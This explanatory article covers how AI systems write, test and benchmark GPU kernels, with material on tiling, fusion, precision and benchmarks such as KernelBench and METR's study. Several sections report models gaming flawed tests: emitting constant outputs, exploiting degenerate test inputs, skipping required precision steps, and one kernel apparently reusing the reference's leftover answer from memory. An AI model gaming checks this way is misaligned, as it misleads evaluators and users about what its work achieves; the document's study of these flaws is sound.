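# AI-generated GPU kernels: how they are written, tested and put into use

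## What a GPU kernel is and what makes one fast

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU) and carries out one step of a larger computation, such as multiplying two matrices. Running an AI model involves a long sequence of such steps, so its kernels largely determine how long it takes to train and how much each answer costs to produce. Until recently, specialists wrote nearly all kernels by hand. Language models and evolutionary search programs now write them too, and their developers have reported speedups from a few per cent to a hundredfold. To judge these speedups, a reader needs to know roughly what takes time on a GPU and why two correct programs can give results that differ in the last digits.

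### Threads and memory

A program starts on the CPU, the computer's ordinary processor, which passes suitable work to the GPU by launching a kernel there. A launch starts many copies of the same code at once, sometimes millions, according to NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, a chapter of the company's GPU manual. Each copy is called a thread. The kernel below is written in CUDA, NVIDIA's extension of C++. It performs ReLU, a common neural network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

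```
__global__ void relu(const float* x, float* y, int n) {
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (i < n) y[i] = x[i] > 0.0f ? x[i] : 0.0f;
}
```

Each thread computes its own index `i` from its block number and its position within the block, then reads one number and writes one number. The check against `n` is needed because every block has the same number of threads, so the last block usually has more threads than it needs.

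The division into blocks matches the layout of the chip. A GPU contains many streaming multiprocessors, each with its own arithmetic units and a little fast memory. A block runs on a single multiprocessor, where its threads can exchange data and synchronise. Blocks may run in any order, so one block generally cannot rely on another's results. Within a block, the hardware groups threads into warps of 32, and all the threads in a warp execute the same instruction at the same time. When an `if` sends half of a warp's threads down each branch, the warp runs the two branches in turn, with half its threads idle in each.

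Memory comes in levels, and the small ones are the fast ones. NVIDIA's *CUDA Programming and Optimization* (2024) gives these sizes for the H200, a data-centre GPU with 132 multiprocessors:

| Level | Available to | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | one thread | 65,536 registers of 32 bits per multiprocessor |
| Shared memory and L1 cache | shared memory: one block; L1: one multiprocessor | 256 KB per multiprocessor |
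| L2 cache | the whole chip | 50 MB |
| Main (global) memory | the whole chip | 141 GB, at 4.8 terabytes per second |

The order in which threads access main memory can change a kernel's speed without changing its result. The GPU fetches data from main memory in pieces of 32 bytes. If the 32 threads of a warp read neighbouring 4-byte numbers, four fetches bring in exactly the 128 bytes they need. If the numbers are 32 bytes or more apart, each thread needs its own fetch, and the GPU moves 1,024 bytes to use 128 of them. NVIDIA's *Writing CUDA SIMT Kernels* gives the efficiency of this second pattern as 12.5 per cent.

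### Arithmetic and data movement

A kernel reads its inputs, calculates and writes its outputs. With enough threads active, the GPU overlaps the calculating with the reading and writing, so whichever takes longer sets the running time. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* estimates which will take longer by comparing the kernel's ratio of operations to bytes moved with the same ratio for the chip. The V100, an older NVIDIA GPU, can do 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second in its Tensor Cores, which are special units for multiplying matrices, and can move about 900 gigabytes per second to and from main memory, a ratio of about 139 operations per byte. A kernel with a ratio above that is limited by arithmetic on this chip, and one below it by memory.

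Take a matrix with M rows and K columns, multiplied by one with K rows and N columns. Each of the M × N results needs K multiplications and K additions, hence 2MNK operations in all. With 2-byte numbers the traffic is 2(MK + KN + MN) bytes. When all three dimensions are 8,192, NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* puts the ratio at 2,730 operations per byte, far above 139. In time, that is 8.8 milliseconds of arithmetic against 0.45 of data movement. ReLU is the opposite case. It reads two bytes, does one comparison and writes two bytes, a ratio of 0.25. Applied to a matrix of the same size, it spends 0.3 milliseconds on moving data, while the comparisons would take about 0.005 even at a tenth of the chip's peak rate. (The same sums give the hardware limit, the shortest time any kernel could take.)

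The same operation can be limited by compute or by memory, depending on the shape of its data. If one dimension of that matrix product shrinks from 8,192 to 128, the ratio falls to 124, just low enough to make the operation memory-limited. With a batch of one, the kernel multiplies a matrix by a single vector, and the ratio drops to about 1. A language model does mostly this kind of multiplication when it writes text for one user.

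All this assumes that the kernel loads each number from main memory only once. That takes planning in a matrix multiplication, because each input number contributes to thousands of outputs. Kernels therefore divide the output into rectangular tiles and assign each tile to one thread block. To compute a 128 × 128 tile, the block repeatedly loads 128 numbers from each input matrix into fast memory and does 16,384 multiply-adds with them, using each number 128 times. With larger tiles, each loaded number is used more times, but there are fewer tiles to spread across the chip.

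A kernel tuned for one matrix size may be a poor choice for a size very close to it. NVIDIA's matrix guide gives an example on the A100, the V100's successor, which has 108 multiprocessors. The matrix product splits into exactly 108 tiles of 256 × 128, one for each multiprocessor. Widening the output from 1,536 columns to 1,544 adds only half a per cent more work but raises the number of tiles to 117. The nine extra tiles have to run in a second round, which leaves 99 multiprocessors idle and roughly doubles the running time.

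### PyTorch and fusion

Most AI researchers don't write kernels. They describe a model in PyTorch, an open-source Python library, which calls a ready-made kernel for each operation. To multiply matrices on NVIDIA hardware, PyTorch calls cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library of tuned routines, which picks a tile size based on the matrices' dimensions.

In its usual "eager" mode, PyTorch runs operations one at a time. If a model doubles every number in an array, adds 1 and applies ReLU, three separate kernels each read a whole array from main memory and write one back. A single kernel can read each number once, do all three steps while the number is in a register, and write the result once. This reduces the passes over memory from six to two. For 100 million 32-bit numbers, the traffic falls from 2.4 gigabytes to 0.8, and since all three steps are memory-limited, the running time should fall to about a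 third.

This is called fusion. Horace He, then an engineer on the PyTorch team, ranked it as the most important optimisation in deep-learning compilers in *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles* (2022). He tested a fused kernel that doubled each number repeatedly. The running time hardly changed until the kernel was doing 64 multiplications per number, because up to that point the arithmetic units were mostly waiting for data. Fusion is useful for steps that do little arithmetic, such as normalisation and elementwise operations. In BERT, an early language model, everything other than matrix multiplication accounts for 0.2 per cent of the arithmetic, but by the figures He quotes, the normalisation steps run at 1/250 of the arithmetic rate of the matrix multiplications and the elementwise steps at 1/700.

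Fusion also reduces the number of kernel launches. Python and PyTorch take time to select each kernel, and in the time Python takes to add two numbers, an A100 could do 9.75 million operations. PyTorch makes up for this delay by queuing kernels in advance, which works only if each kernel runs long enough to cover the delay. *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes a single kernel that runs the entire forward pass (the computation from input to output) of a small language model. On an H100, a close relative of the H200, it ran more than 1.5 times as fast as existing systems and used 78 per cent of the memory bandwidth.

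PyTorch can't fuse operations in eager mode because it launches each kernel before it receives the next operation. The function `torch.compile`, which takes one line of code to use, first captures the sequence of operations and then generates fused kernels for it. The host who introduced He's talk *Building Machine Learning Systems for a Trillion Trillion Floating Point Operations* put the speedup at two to four times, a rough estimate that still gives the order of magnitude. A new kernel that beats eager PyTorch by that much may therefore offer no advantage over `torch.compile`.

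### Number formats and rounding

A kernel can also run faster if it calculates with fewer digits. A computer stores a fractional number much as scientific notation does, with an exponent for its size and a fixed number of binary digits, called fraction bits, for its precision. FP32, the ordinary 32-bit format, has 23 fraction bits. BF16 takes half the space and covers nearly the same range of sizes, but has only 7 fraction bits. TF32 is a mode of the Tensor Cores, the GPU's matrix units. The numbers stay in memory as FP32, but the Tensor Cores read only the first 10 fraction bits of each input, as PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) describes.

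| Format | Fraction bits | Gap between 1 and the next number | Peak rate on an H100, trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 67 |
| TF32 | 10 | 0.00098 | about 495 |
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0078 | about 990 |

The rates in the table come from NVIDIA's H100 datasheet. The datasheet's TF32 and BF16 figures include a twofold speedup from skipping zeros in specially prepared matrices, so the table halves them. At these rates, a kernel can run several times faster just by doing an FP32 job in TF32. By default, PyTorch leaves TF32 off for matrix multiplications and on for convolutions, the sliding-window sums in image models.

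Limited precision also means that the order of additions can change the answer. In FP32, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because near 100 million the format can represent only every eighth whole number, so 100,000,001 rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting first and then adding the 1 gives 1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, adds the same eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals, all of them tiny.

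To sum a long list quickly, a kernel splits it among threads and then combines the partial sums. The best split depends on the chip and the size of the problem, so kernels add numbers in different orders. Thinking Machines multiplied one row of a matrix on its own, then multiplied the full 2,048-row matrix and compared the same row in both results. The entries differed by as much as 1,669. Neither result was a mistake. Each entry was a sum of 4,096 products, some as large as a million, so the difference was less than a millionth of the products' combined magnitude.

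Programmers cannot control some of this variation. *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* notes that NVIDIA's documentation does not specify the order in which those units add numbers. When several blocks use atomic additions to update the same memory location, the order depends on which block finishes first, so the same kernel can give slightly different results on two runs with the same input. PyTorch does not guarantee bit-for-bit identical results even between its own releases. Anyone who checks a new kernel against an old one therefore has to decide how much difference to accept.

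### The backward pass

Running a finished model takes only the forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes gradients, meaning how the model's error would change with a small change in each of its adjustable numbers. PyTorch supplies the backward step for its built-in operations, but the author of a custom kernel must write it. The backward step for ReLU is trivial, since it passes the gradient through wherever the input was positive and sets it to zero elsewhere. The backward step for a matrix product Y = XW takes two more matrix products. If G is the gradient for Y, the gradient for X is GWᵀ and the gradient for W is XᵀG.

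A fused forward kernel saves time by not writing its intermediate results to memory, but the backward pass may need them. The programmer must then either store them or compute them again. FlashAttention is a widely used fused kernel for the step in which a language model relates the words of a text to one another. Its backward pass is one of the few common operations that become significantly slower without atomic additions. According to Thinking Machines, the standard version in Triton, a higher-level kernel language, avoids atomic additions by recomputing intermediate results, which takes 40 per cent more arithmetic.

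### Writing kernels by hand

In CUDA, the programmer controls individual threads and decides what goes into shared memory. In Triton, the programmer writes operations on whole blocks of data, and the compiler assigns the threads and arranges the memory accesses. Most of the GPU kernels that `torch.compile` generates are also in Triton. Many people have chosen Triton because it is more convenient. *KernelEvolve* (2026), a paper on Meta's system for generating kernels, reports that the company has more than 8,000 Triton kernels, which now outnumber its CUDA kernels.

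An expert usually begins with a profiler, a tool that measures where a kernel spends its time. The expert then chooses the tile size and which operations to fuse, and puts a good deal of work into loading the next tile while the arithmetic units process the current one. Much of this knowledge applies to only one chip. Hazy Research (2024) found, when writing kernels for the H100, that the chip seemed to stall at about 63 per cent of its peak without a new set of matrix instructions. Those instructions require data in particular memory layouts, and the group took considerable time to discover that NVIDIA's documentation described some of them incorrectly.

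Meta's engineers estimate that each kernel takes two to eight weeks of expert work for each type of chip, and that new hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months. A company with many models cannot tune everything by hand at that rate. Researchers want automation for a different reason. *KernelBench*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, explains that a promising new model design can look slower than an established one just because nobody has written good kernels for it yet.

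## Choosing the reference program and the benchmark tasks

Before a language model can write a kernel, someone has to define the task, which has four parts: a reference program whose output the kernel must match, the shapes of the inputs, a tolerance (the largest difference from the reference that still counts as correct) and a target chip. *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) fully describes a task from Muon, a method for training neural networks. The reference is a few lines of PyTorch that run five rounds of matrix multiplication. One set of inputs is 32 BF16 matrices of 4,096 × 11,008. The kernel must be written in Triton and run on a B200, an NVIDIA chip one generation newer than the H100.

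A kernel must match the reference program's result but can use a different method. The PyTorch code multiplies the large matrix in every round. Experts do most of the computation on 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, where a multiplication takes about 37 per cent as much arithmetic, and return to the large matrix only midway and at the end. The two methods are mathematically equivalent but round differently in 16-bit arithmetic. The return midway is meant to keep the difference small, but the faster method would still fail a test with a tight enough tolerance.

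### A KernelBench task from prompt to score

KernelBench, which the Scaling Intelligence Lab released in February 2025, has 250 tasks. The reference program for one of them, slightly shortened, looks like this:

```
class Model(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, A, B):
        return torch.matmul(A, B)

M, N, K = 256, 256, 131072

def get_inputs():
    return [torch.randn(M, K), torch.randn(K, N)]
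```

This shape is awkward because the result has only 256 × 256 entries, but each is a sum of 131,072 products. If each thread block computed one 128 × 128 tile of the result, only four blocks would have work and most of the chip would be idle. A fast kernel has to split each sum among many blocks and then combine the partial sums.

The lab sends the model this program with a fixed prompt that includes one worked example, a CUDA kernel that adds two arrays. The prompt allows the model to choose which operations to replace, to fuse operations and to change the algorithm. The model must return a class called `ModelNew` that PyTorch can run in place of `Model`. In the lab's sample answer, each thread computes one entry of the output by looping through all 131,072 products. The code is easy to read, but it uses no tiles, shared memory or Tensor Cores.

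The harness compiles the answer and runs both programs on five sets of random inputs. The kernel counts as correct if the outputs have the same shape and agree within the tolerance every time. To measure speed, the harness runs each program three times to warm up, then times 100 more runs. The speedup is PyTorch's mean time divided by the kernel's. For example, if PyTorch took 2 milliseconds and a correct kernel took 8, the speedup would be 0.25×, and nobody would use the kernel because it takes four times as long as PyTorch.

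KernelBench lets the user choose the target chip, so a score means little without the name of the chip. Kernels written by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, beat PyTorch on 36 per cent of the Level 2 tasks on an NVIDIA L40S GPU and on 47 per cent on an NVIDIA A10G.

### Levels and scores

Level 1 has 100 tasks, each a single operation such as a matrix product or a convolution. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, which a good kernel would fuse. Level 3 has 50 complete networks.

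The score is called fast_p: the share of all tasks for which the model's kernel is correct and has a speedup greater than p. Take five invented results:

| Task | Baseline (ms) | Kernel (ms) | Speedup | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.2 | 2.0 | 2.6× | correct |
| B | 3.9 | 3.0 | 1.3× | correct |
| C | 2.1 | 3.0 | 0.7× | correct |
| D | 10.0 | 2.0 | 5.0× | wrong |
| E | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0× | correct |

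Kernels A, B and E are correct and faster than the baseline, so fast_1 is 3/5, or 60 per cent. Only A counts towards fast_2, which is 20 per cent, because D is wrong and E is exactly twice as fast, not more. With p = 0, the score is the share of correct kernels, here 80 per cent. If A were 260 times as fast instead of 2.6, none of these scores would change, so one extreme result affects fast_p much less than it affects an average speedup.

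In the lab's first tests, each model had one attempt per task. DeepSeek R1 beat ordinary eager PyTorch on 12 per cent of Level 1 tasks, 36 per cent of Level 2 and 2 per cent of Level 3, or 49 of the 250 tasks in all. OpenAI's o1 beat it on 40 and GPT-4o on nine. The paper's main finding was therefore that the best models matched PyTorch in under 20 per cent of cases.

That is no longer true. PyTorch's *KernelAgent*, a system of several cooperating agents, has since produced correct kernels for all 250 tasks. On Level 1, its kernels ran on average 1.56 times as fast as the output of `torch.compile`. Wizwand's *Kernel Generation on KernelBench AVG Level-1 2 3*, a page of collected results, lists March 2026 fast_1 scores of 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 74 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Both models worked inside a search framework called Kernel-Smith, so some of the rise since 2025 probably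 comes from extra attempts rather than better models.

### Tasks that let the wrong kernels pass

Some of the original tasks could be solved without doing the computation. Softmax turns a classifier's raw scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each of n numbers by the sum of all n exponentials. The results add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n. If a task takes the mean of a softmax over 1,000 classes, the answer is 0.001 whatever the input, and a kernel can write that constant without reading any data. Comparing the kernel's output with the reference program's can't catch this, because the constant is the right answer.

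Small outputs cause a similar problem. If the tolerance is 0.01 and the correct values all lie between −0.005 and 0.005, a kernel that writes only zeros passes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, removed 43 tasks from its own tests for faults like this.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how the lab repaired most of the faulty tasks instead of dropping them. In several Level 2 tasks, a softmax cancelled the earlier operations because it came after a step that averaged everything down to a single number, and the softmax of a single number is always 1. The lab reordered such sequences and restored missing layers. It also rewrote the recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, so they no longer carried information from one test call to the next. It kept some operations that METR had objected to, because real models contain them.

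Other tasks were too short. Dozens of them finished within microseconds on an H100, and launching a kernel takes microseconds too. Suppose the launch takes 10 microseconds, the reference's calculation 3 and the new kernel's calculation 1. The measured speedup is 13/11, or about 1.2×, although the new kernel calculates three times as fast. Overhead can also flatter a kernel. `torch.compile` adds a small fixed delay to each call, and when the lab used it as the baseline in place of eager PyTorch, DeepSeek R1's fast_1 on Level 1 rose from 12 to 38 per cent with the same kernels. In v0.1 the lab resized the inputs so that the Level 1 and Level 2 tasks take between 1 and 15 milliseconds on an H100:

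| Task | Before (ms) | After (ms) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square matrix multiplication | 0.347 | 3.81 | 11× |
| Batched matrix multiplication | 0.104 | 8.47 | 81× |
| ReLU | 0.013 | 6.97 | about 530× |
| Sum of an array | 0.0148 | 5.41 | about 365× |

Even with a sound reference and a sensible size, the input values can make a task easier than intended. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found this in two of their own tasks in *Omokage*, a study of kernels for scientific computing from the Japanese research institute RIKEN. In one, the kernel had to find the shortest path between every pair of points in a network. The random distances included so many zeros that a path of length zero connected every pair, so every correct answer was zero. Four models wrote kernels that exploited this and ran 24 to 78 times as fast as the supposed hardware limit. In the other task, the kernel had to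 solve a system of linear equations, and the test used special matrices that a simple iterative method can solve quickly. Five models switched to that method, which slows down or fails on other matrices. The researchers replaced the distances with measured internet delays and the special matrices with general ones. When they ran all the models again, only one solution across the two tasks still beat the limit, and it did so by using reduced precision.

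A tolerance can also be too loose to check the feature a task is meant to test. Arledge (2026) published *KernelBench-Hard*, a set of tasks that builds on KernelBench, with two faults of this kind documented. One task is a softmax with Kahan summation, a technique that tracks the digits lost in each addition and puts them back. On the test inputs, the lost digits make too little difference to fail the check, so a kernel that leaves the technique out passes and runs about twice as fast. The other task is a matrix multiplication in 8-bit numbers, but an agent can score 80 to 90 per cent of the chip's peak by working in BF16 and skipping the conversion to 8 bits.

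### What models can and cannot write

A single score over a mixed set of tasks doesn't show which kinds of kernel a model can write. *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) sorted 176 tasks into 15 categories and reported results for five ways of generating Triton kernels. GEAK, an agent system built on DeepSeek-V3.2, did best, with 30.7 per cent of its kernels correct. An unspecified version of Claude reached 22.7 per cent in a single attempt. A task's category predicted correctness better than the choice of system did. The four systems that solved any tasks got an average of 40 per cent of the mathematical functions right, but only 11 per cent of the fused kernels. For 72 per cent of the 60 fusion tasks, no system produced a correct kernel.

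One of GEAK's failures shows why fusion is hard. Each line of its Triton kernel was reasonable, but the lines were wrong in combination. The task was to average the exponentials of the numbers in an array. The kernel read the array in fixed-size blocks and filled the unused places in the last block with zeros, which is standard and harmless in a plain sum. But the exponential of 0 is 1, so each of these zeros added 1 to the total.

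The five systems did worst on quantisation, which means storing numbers as small integers, often of 8 or 4 bits, with a scale factor for converting them back. None of them solved any of the six tasks, although many of the kernels compiled. Wang and colleagues did not allow PyTorch's ready-made quantisation functions, so the model had to work out the scale factors and conversions itself.

The same paper also shows how much a result depends on the set-up. KernelAgent had a perfect record on KernelBench but got 10.8 per cent of the KernelBenchX tasks right. The testers ran it on DeepSeek-V3.2 with at most five rounds of revision and switched off the part that handles fusion. The tests were also stricter, with occasional very large numbers among the inputs. Of the correct kernels from all systems, 46.6 per cent were slower than eager PyTorch.

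By autumn 2026, correctness on demanding single-GPU tasks was much less of a problem. In October 2026 Li and colleagues tested five models on 26 tasks drawn from expert-written software, including attention, quantisation and other common operations. Each agent could compile, test and revise for up to 350 turns. Without help, 93.1 per cent of the attempts produced a kernel that was correct for every input shape. But the models could write much faster kernels than they came up with alone. When the researchers repeated the runs with a written explanation of the experts' design, but not their code, the average speedup of the three strongest models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol) rose from 1.69× to 2.49×.

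Work spread over several GPUs was still hard in June 2026. Large models rarely fit on one chip, and passing data between chips can take longer than the calculations. Together AI's *ParallelKernelBench* (2026) has 87 multi-GPU problems taken from real software. The baseline uses PyTorch with NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs. The model being tested has to replace this baseline with a kernel that moves the data directly over NVLink, the fast connection between the chips.

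| Model | Correct, one attempt | Correct and faster, one attempt | Correct, best of three | Correct and faster, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 22 | 36 | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 12 | 30 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20 | 12 | 31 | 20 |
| GLM-5.1 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The weaker models mostly wrote code that did not compile. The stronger ones more often wrote kernels that ran but gave wrong results, or that hung because the GPUs were waiting for one another. Gemini 3 Pro reached 35 correct solutions when Together AI gave it a compiler, tests and timings, but it stopped improving after about 20 revisions. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these figures describe the first half of 2026.

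A few of the successes were still notable. NVIDIA's reinforcement learning software includes a step that had no optimised public version, and one of Gemini 3 Pro's kernels speeds it up. Another generated kernel, which combines a matrix multiplication with an exchange of data, took 87.9 microseconds against the baseline's 320.6, a speedup of 3.6×, but it was about 18 times slower than the estimated hardware limit of 4.99 microseconds.

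### Scoring against the hardware limit

A speedup depends on how slow the baseline was. *SOL-ExecBench*, from NVIDIA (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), therefore scores kernels by how close they come to the hardware limit. The team used a language model to extract 7,400 pieces of computation from 124 AI models, then selected 209, including 46 backward passes. Another 26 problems come from FlashInfer-Bench, which is based on running services, bringing the total to 235. Most problems come with about 16 sets of input shapes, so a kernel tuned for a single size does poorly. For ordinary number formats, the team set the tolerance by running the reference repeatedly on random inputs, measuring how much tolerance it needed and adding a margin of 25 per cent.

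The reference program in this set is there only to define the correct result, and a separate, faster program serves as the baseline. If T is the kernel's running time, B the baseline's and L the hardware limit, the score is

(B − L) / ((T − L) + (B − L)).

A kernel as fast as the baseline scores 0.5, and one at the limit scores 1. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline is 100 microseconds, a kernel that takes 60 microseconds scores 0.83. NVIDIA has not released its baselines and may replace them with faster ones. If the baseline in this example fell to 70 microseconds, the same kernel would score only 0.67. Scores from different releases therefore aren't directly comparable.

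NVIDIA's own agents reached a median score of 0.732 in March 2026, measured with the PyTorch reference as the baseline. A kernel with that score has closed about 63 per cent of the gap between PyTorch and the limit. Lin and colleagues could infer little about the remaining gap from speedup alone, because some kernels with a 3× speedup had closed less than a fifth of the gap and others more than four fifths. The agents did as well on low-precision tasks as on the rest, with a median of 0.757. This differs from the KernelBenchX result, but NVIDIA's agents worked in PyTorch and could presumably call its low-precision routines, while the KernelBenchX systems had to write that part themselves. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, later ran a team of agents on the same 235 problems and reported solutions to all of them.

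The KernelBench-Hard board scores a kernel by the share of the chip's peak rate it reaches, averaged over the input shapes, so it needs no baseline. A memory-limited kernel that moves 900 gigabytes per second on a card capable of 1,800 scores 0.5. The board had seven problems on one type of GPU in May 2026. Arledge has since described it, in a funding request on Manifund, as six problems on three types. He runs it alone and outside his job, and publishes the full transcript of every run. He checks each result for cheating before listing it, and has disqualified several that looked impressive. On a companion board for kernels that fuse a whole computation, Claude Fable 5 produced a single kernel 18.7 times as fast as the reference. Unlike a KernelBench-Hard score, this speedup depends on how slow the reference was.

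A calculated hardware limit also rests on assumptions about the method, so a program can exceed the limit if it doesn't fit them. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues published results for 28 models that were asked to translate 30 scientific programs from ordinary C into CUDA for NVIDIA's B300, with no limit on time or cost. On the programs it got right, Gemini 4 Neon averaged 2.0 times the performance that the calculated limit allows. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.6 times, and Kimi K3, the best model with downloadable weights, averaged 0.32 times.

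Kernels could beat the researchers' calculated speed limit without exceeding what the chip can do, because the limit applied only to the original algorithm, in the original number format, on the GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units. In 66 solutions that kept the algorithm, the models beat the limit by moving work to faster units that used a narrower format, and the solutions that worked with fractional numbers recovered the lost accuracy. In another 37, the models kept data on the chip over several time steps of a simulation, while the limit assumed that the kernel would access main memory at every step. Sometimes the models changed the algorithm. Neon's fastest kernel replaced more than 600 simulation steps with one precomputed operation and ran at 201 times the limit, which raises Neon's average. On the 24 programs where no model changed the algorithm, Opus 5.5 led with 1.6 times the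 limit, compared with 1.4 for Neon.

Whether such a shortcut is legitimate depends on what the task is meant to represent. Zhang and colleagues accepted the skipped time steps because the method works for any starting values. They rejected the iterative equation solver as cheating because it relied on a special property of the test matrices, although the task description had mentioned that property. A user with such matrices would want the faster solver, and a geophysicist who needs the state of a simulation at every step could not use a kernel that skips to the end.

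## How AI systems generate kernels

There are two main ways to get faster kernels from a language model. One is search, in which an existing model writes many kernels while another program tests each one and selects which to build on. The other is to train the model further so that it writes better kernels to begin with. Developers often combine the two by using a trained model in a search. A team spends compute on training once, but on search for every new kernel.

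### The search loop

A search starts from the reference program and repeats six steps:

1. The model proposes a kernel, either from scratch or by changing an earlier one.
2. The harness compiles the kernel and returns any error messages.
3. The harness runs the kernel on test inputs and compares the output with the reference program's.
4. If the output is correct, the harness times the kernel.
5. A profiler measures what held the kernel back, such as slow memory access or idle threads.
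6. The search program chooses a kernel to revise and writes the next prompt.

Many systems skip the profiler and give the model only the running time. *CudaForge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses all six steps, with two copies of OpenAI's o3 model. The Coder writes the kernels, and the Judge reads the error messages or the profile and recommends one change per round.

In one example, the Coder wrote a kernel for cross-entropy loss, a common measure of a classifier's error. The profiler showed that 23.7 per cent of the active warps were waiting for other threads in their block. The Judge advised the Coder to let threads within a warp pass numbers to each other directly. This cut synchronisation points from 16 to 2, and the speedup rose from 1.66× to 2.42×. Two rounds later the kernel gave wrong results, and the Judge traced the fault to a variable that one thread used before it had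 a value.

By switching off parts of the system, the researchers could see which kind of feedback helped. These are the results on all 250 KernelBench tasks, with up to ten rounds per task:

| Set-up | Correct | Mean speedup over PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| o3, one attempt | 57.6% | 0.68× |
| o3 revising its own kernels, no Judge | 90.8% | 1.11× |
| Judge only corrects errors | 97.6% | 1.22× |
| Judge only advises on speed | 88.4% | 1.51× |
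| Judge does both | 97.6% | 1.68× |

Error messages are enough to make most kernels correct, but much of the speed comes from the profile. The Judge normally receives 24 profiler measurements, chosen because they correlated most strongly with running time. When it received everything the profiler could measure, the mean speedup on a sample of 25 tasks fell from 1.77× to 1.41×.

### METR's KernelAgent study

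KernelBench's first results came from simple prompts that cost less than a dollar per problem. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, published in February 2025, describes what similar models achieved with many more attempts.

By its own count, METR first removed 45 of the 250 tasks in Levels 1 to 3, because their outputs were too close to zero, barely changed with the inputs or were nearly uniform along one dimension. It varied the weights in the reference program for several other tasks so that they would pass these filters. It then added 14 harder tasks, called Level 5, from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, Llama and the video generator Hunyuan Video. The final set had 219 tasks, all forward passes on a single H100.

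METR's agent, KernelAgent, is a different system from PyTorch's agent of the same name. It ran eight attempts in parallel. Whenever one finished, it picked a starting point for the next at random from the finished kernels and the reference program, with faster ones more likely to be chosen. Most models had 300 attempts per problem, but OpenAI's o1, which cost eight times as much, had 40. The models could write PyTorch, Triton or CUDA, and METR gave them documentation for the last two.

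METR scored each task by the fastest correct kernel, or by the reference program if nothing beat it, so no task could score below 1×. It then took the geometric mean, which gives very large speedups less weight than an ordinary average does. The results were:

| Kernels | Average speedup |
|---|---|
| Original KernelBench results, best of several models | 1.05× |
| KernelAgent, best of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | 1.81× |
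| KernelAgent with o3-mini | 1.81× |
| KernelAgent, best of all models | 2.01× |

The results in the first two rows come from the same three models, so METR attributes most of the difference to the agent and better prompts. In the last row, the kernels were more than 5 per cent faster than the reference on 93 per cent of tasks, and the largest speedup was 30×.

METR threw out 18 solutions. Its timer could not reliably measure 17 of them because they used several CUDA streams, which are separate queues of work for the GPU. The other was implausibly fast. It had allocated memory without writing anything to it, and METR believes that this memory still held the correct answer the reference program had just computed.

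Optimising a task with o3-mini paid for itself after an average of 27 hours of H100 use. A 1.81× speedup cuts 27 hours of work to about 15, so the search costs roughly as much as 12 hours on the GPU. METR concluded that generated kernels could help projects that spend only a few hundred dollars on computing, for which a human specialist would be far too expensive. However, the speedup is measured against the original PyTorch code, not against `torch.compile`.

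METR also listed the study's limits. The starting code was plain PyTorch, which is much easier to beat than tuned CUDA. Every task used fixed input shapes and a single GPU, none involved a backward pass, and no human experts tried the same tasks. The check accepted any output within 0.01 of the reference, and METR expected that its filters had missed some faulty tasks. Its agents could not adapt FlashAttention 2 to new requirements. METR estimated that leading AI companies put about five engineer-years into speeding up each new model design, around 100,000 times the resources its agents used.

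### Branching and splitting

METR's agent chose starting points by speed. A search that does this can keep refining one design and never try a fundamentally different one. *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn't Mean to Publish (Yet)* (Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang, May 2025) describes a way to get more variety. The system shows the model the ideas it has already tried and asks for new ones in ordinary English. It then turns each idea into several kernels, and the fastest ones start the next round. The Stanford researchers had only meant to produce training data for another model, but some of the kernels were as fast as PyTorch's own.

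They ran ten Level 1 tasks for five rounds with o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most of the best kernels appeared in round four or five. The published kernels, measured on an L40S GPU, included these:

| Operation | Speedup over PyTorch |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, 4,096 × 4,096 | 1.01× |
| Softmax | 1.12× |
| Convolution | 1.80× |
| Convolution, ReLU and max pooling, fused | 2.90× (1.89× over `torch.compile`) |
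| Layer normalisation | 4.84× |

The researchers also published the history of the convolution kernel. PyTorch took 1.41 milliseconds:

| Round | Idea | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Replace the PyTorch operation with a CUDA kernel | 7.02 |
| 1 | Load unchanging data through a read-only cache | 7.54 |
| 2 | Turn the convolution into a 16-bit matrix product on the Tensor Cores | 3.46 |
| 3 | Load the next data during the current calculation | 3.67 |
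| 4 | Start again from an existing matrix multiplication kernel | 3.46 |
| 5 | Calculate memory positions once and reuse them | 1.91 |
| 6 | Do the same for another dimension of the matrix | 1.37 |

Two of the ideas made the kernel slower, and a search that accepted only immediate improvements would have dropped them. The researchers wrote the idea for round 4 themselves and supplied the matrix multiplication kernel, which the system had generated earlier. The large gain in round 2 came partly from lower precision. The reference program used 32-bit numbers, but the tolerance of 0.01 allowed the kernel to use 16-bit ones. An application that needs full 32-bit accuracy could not use this kernel.

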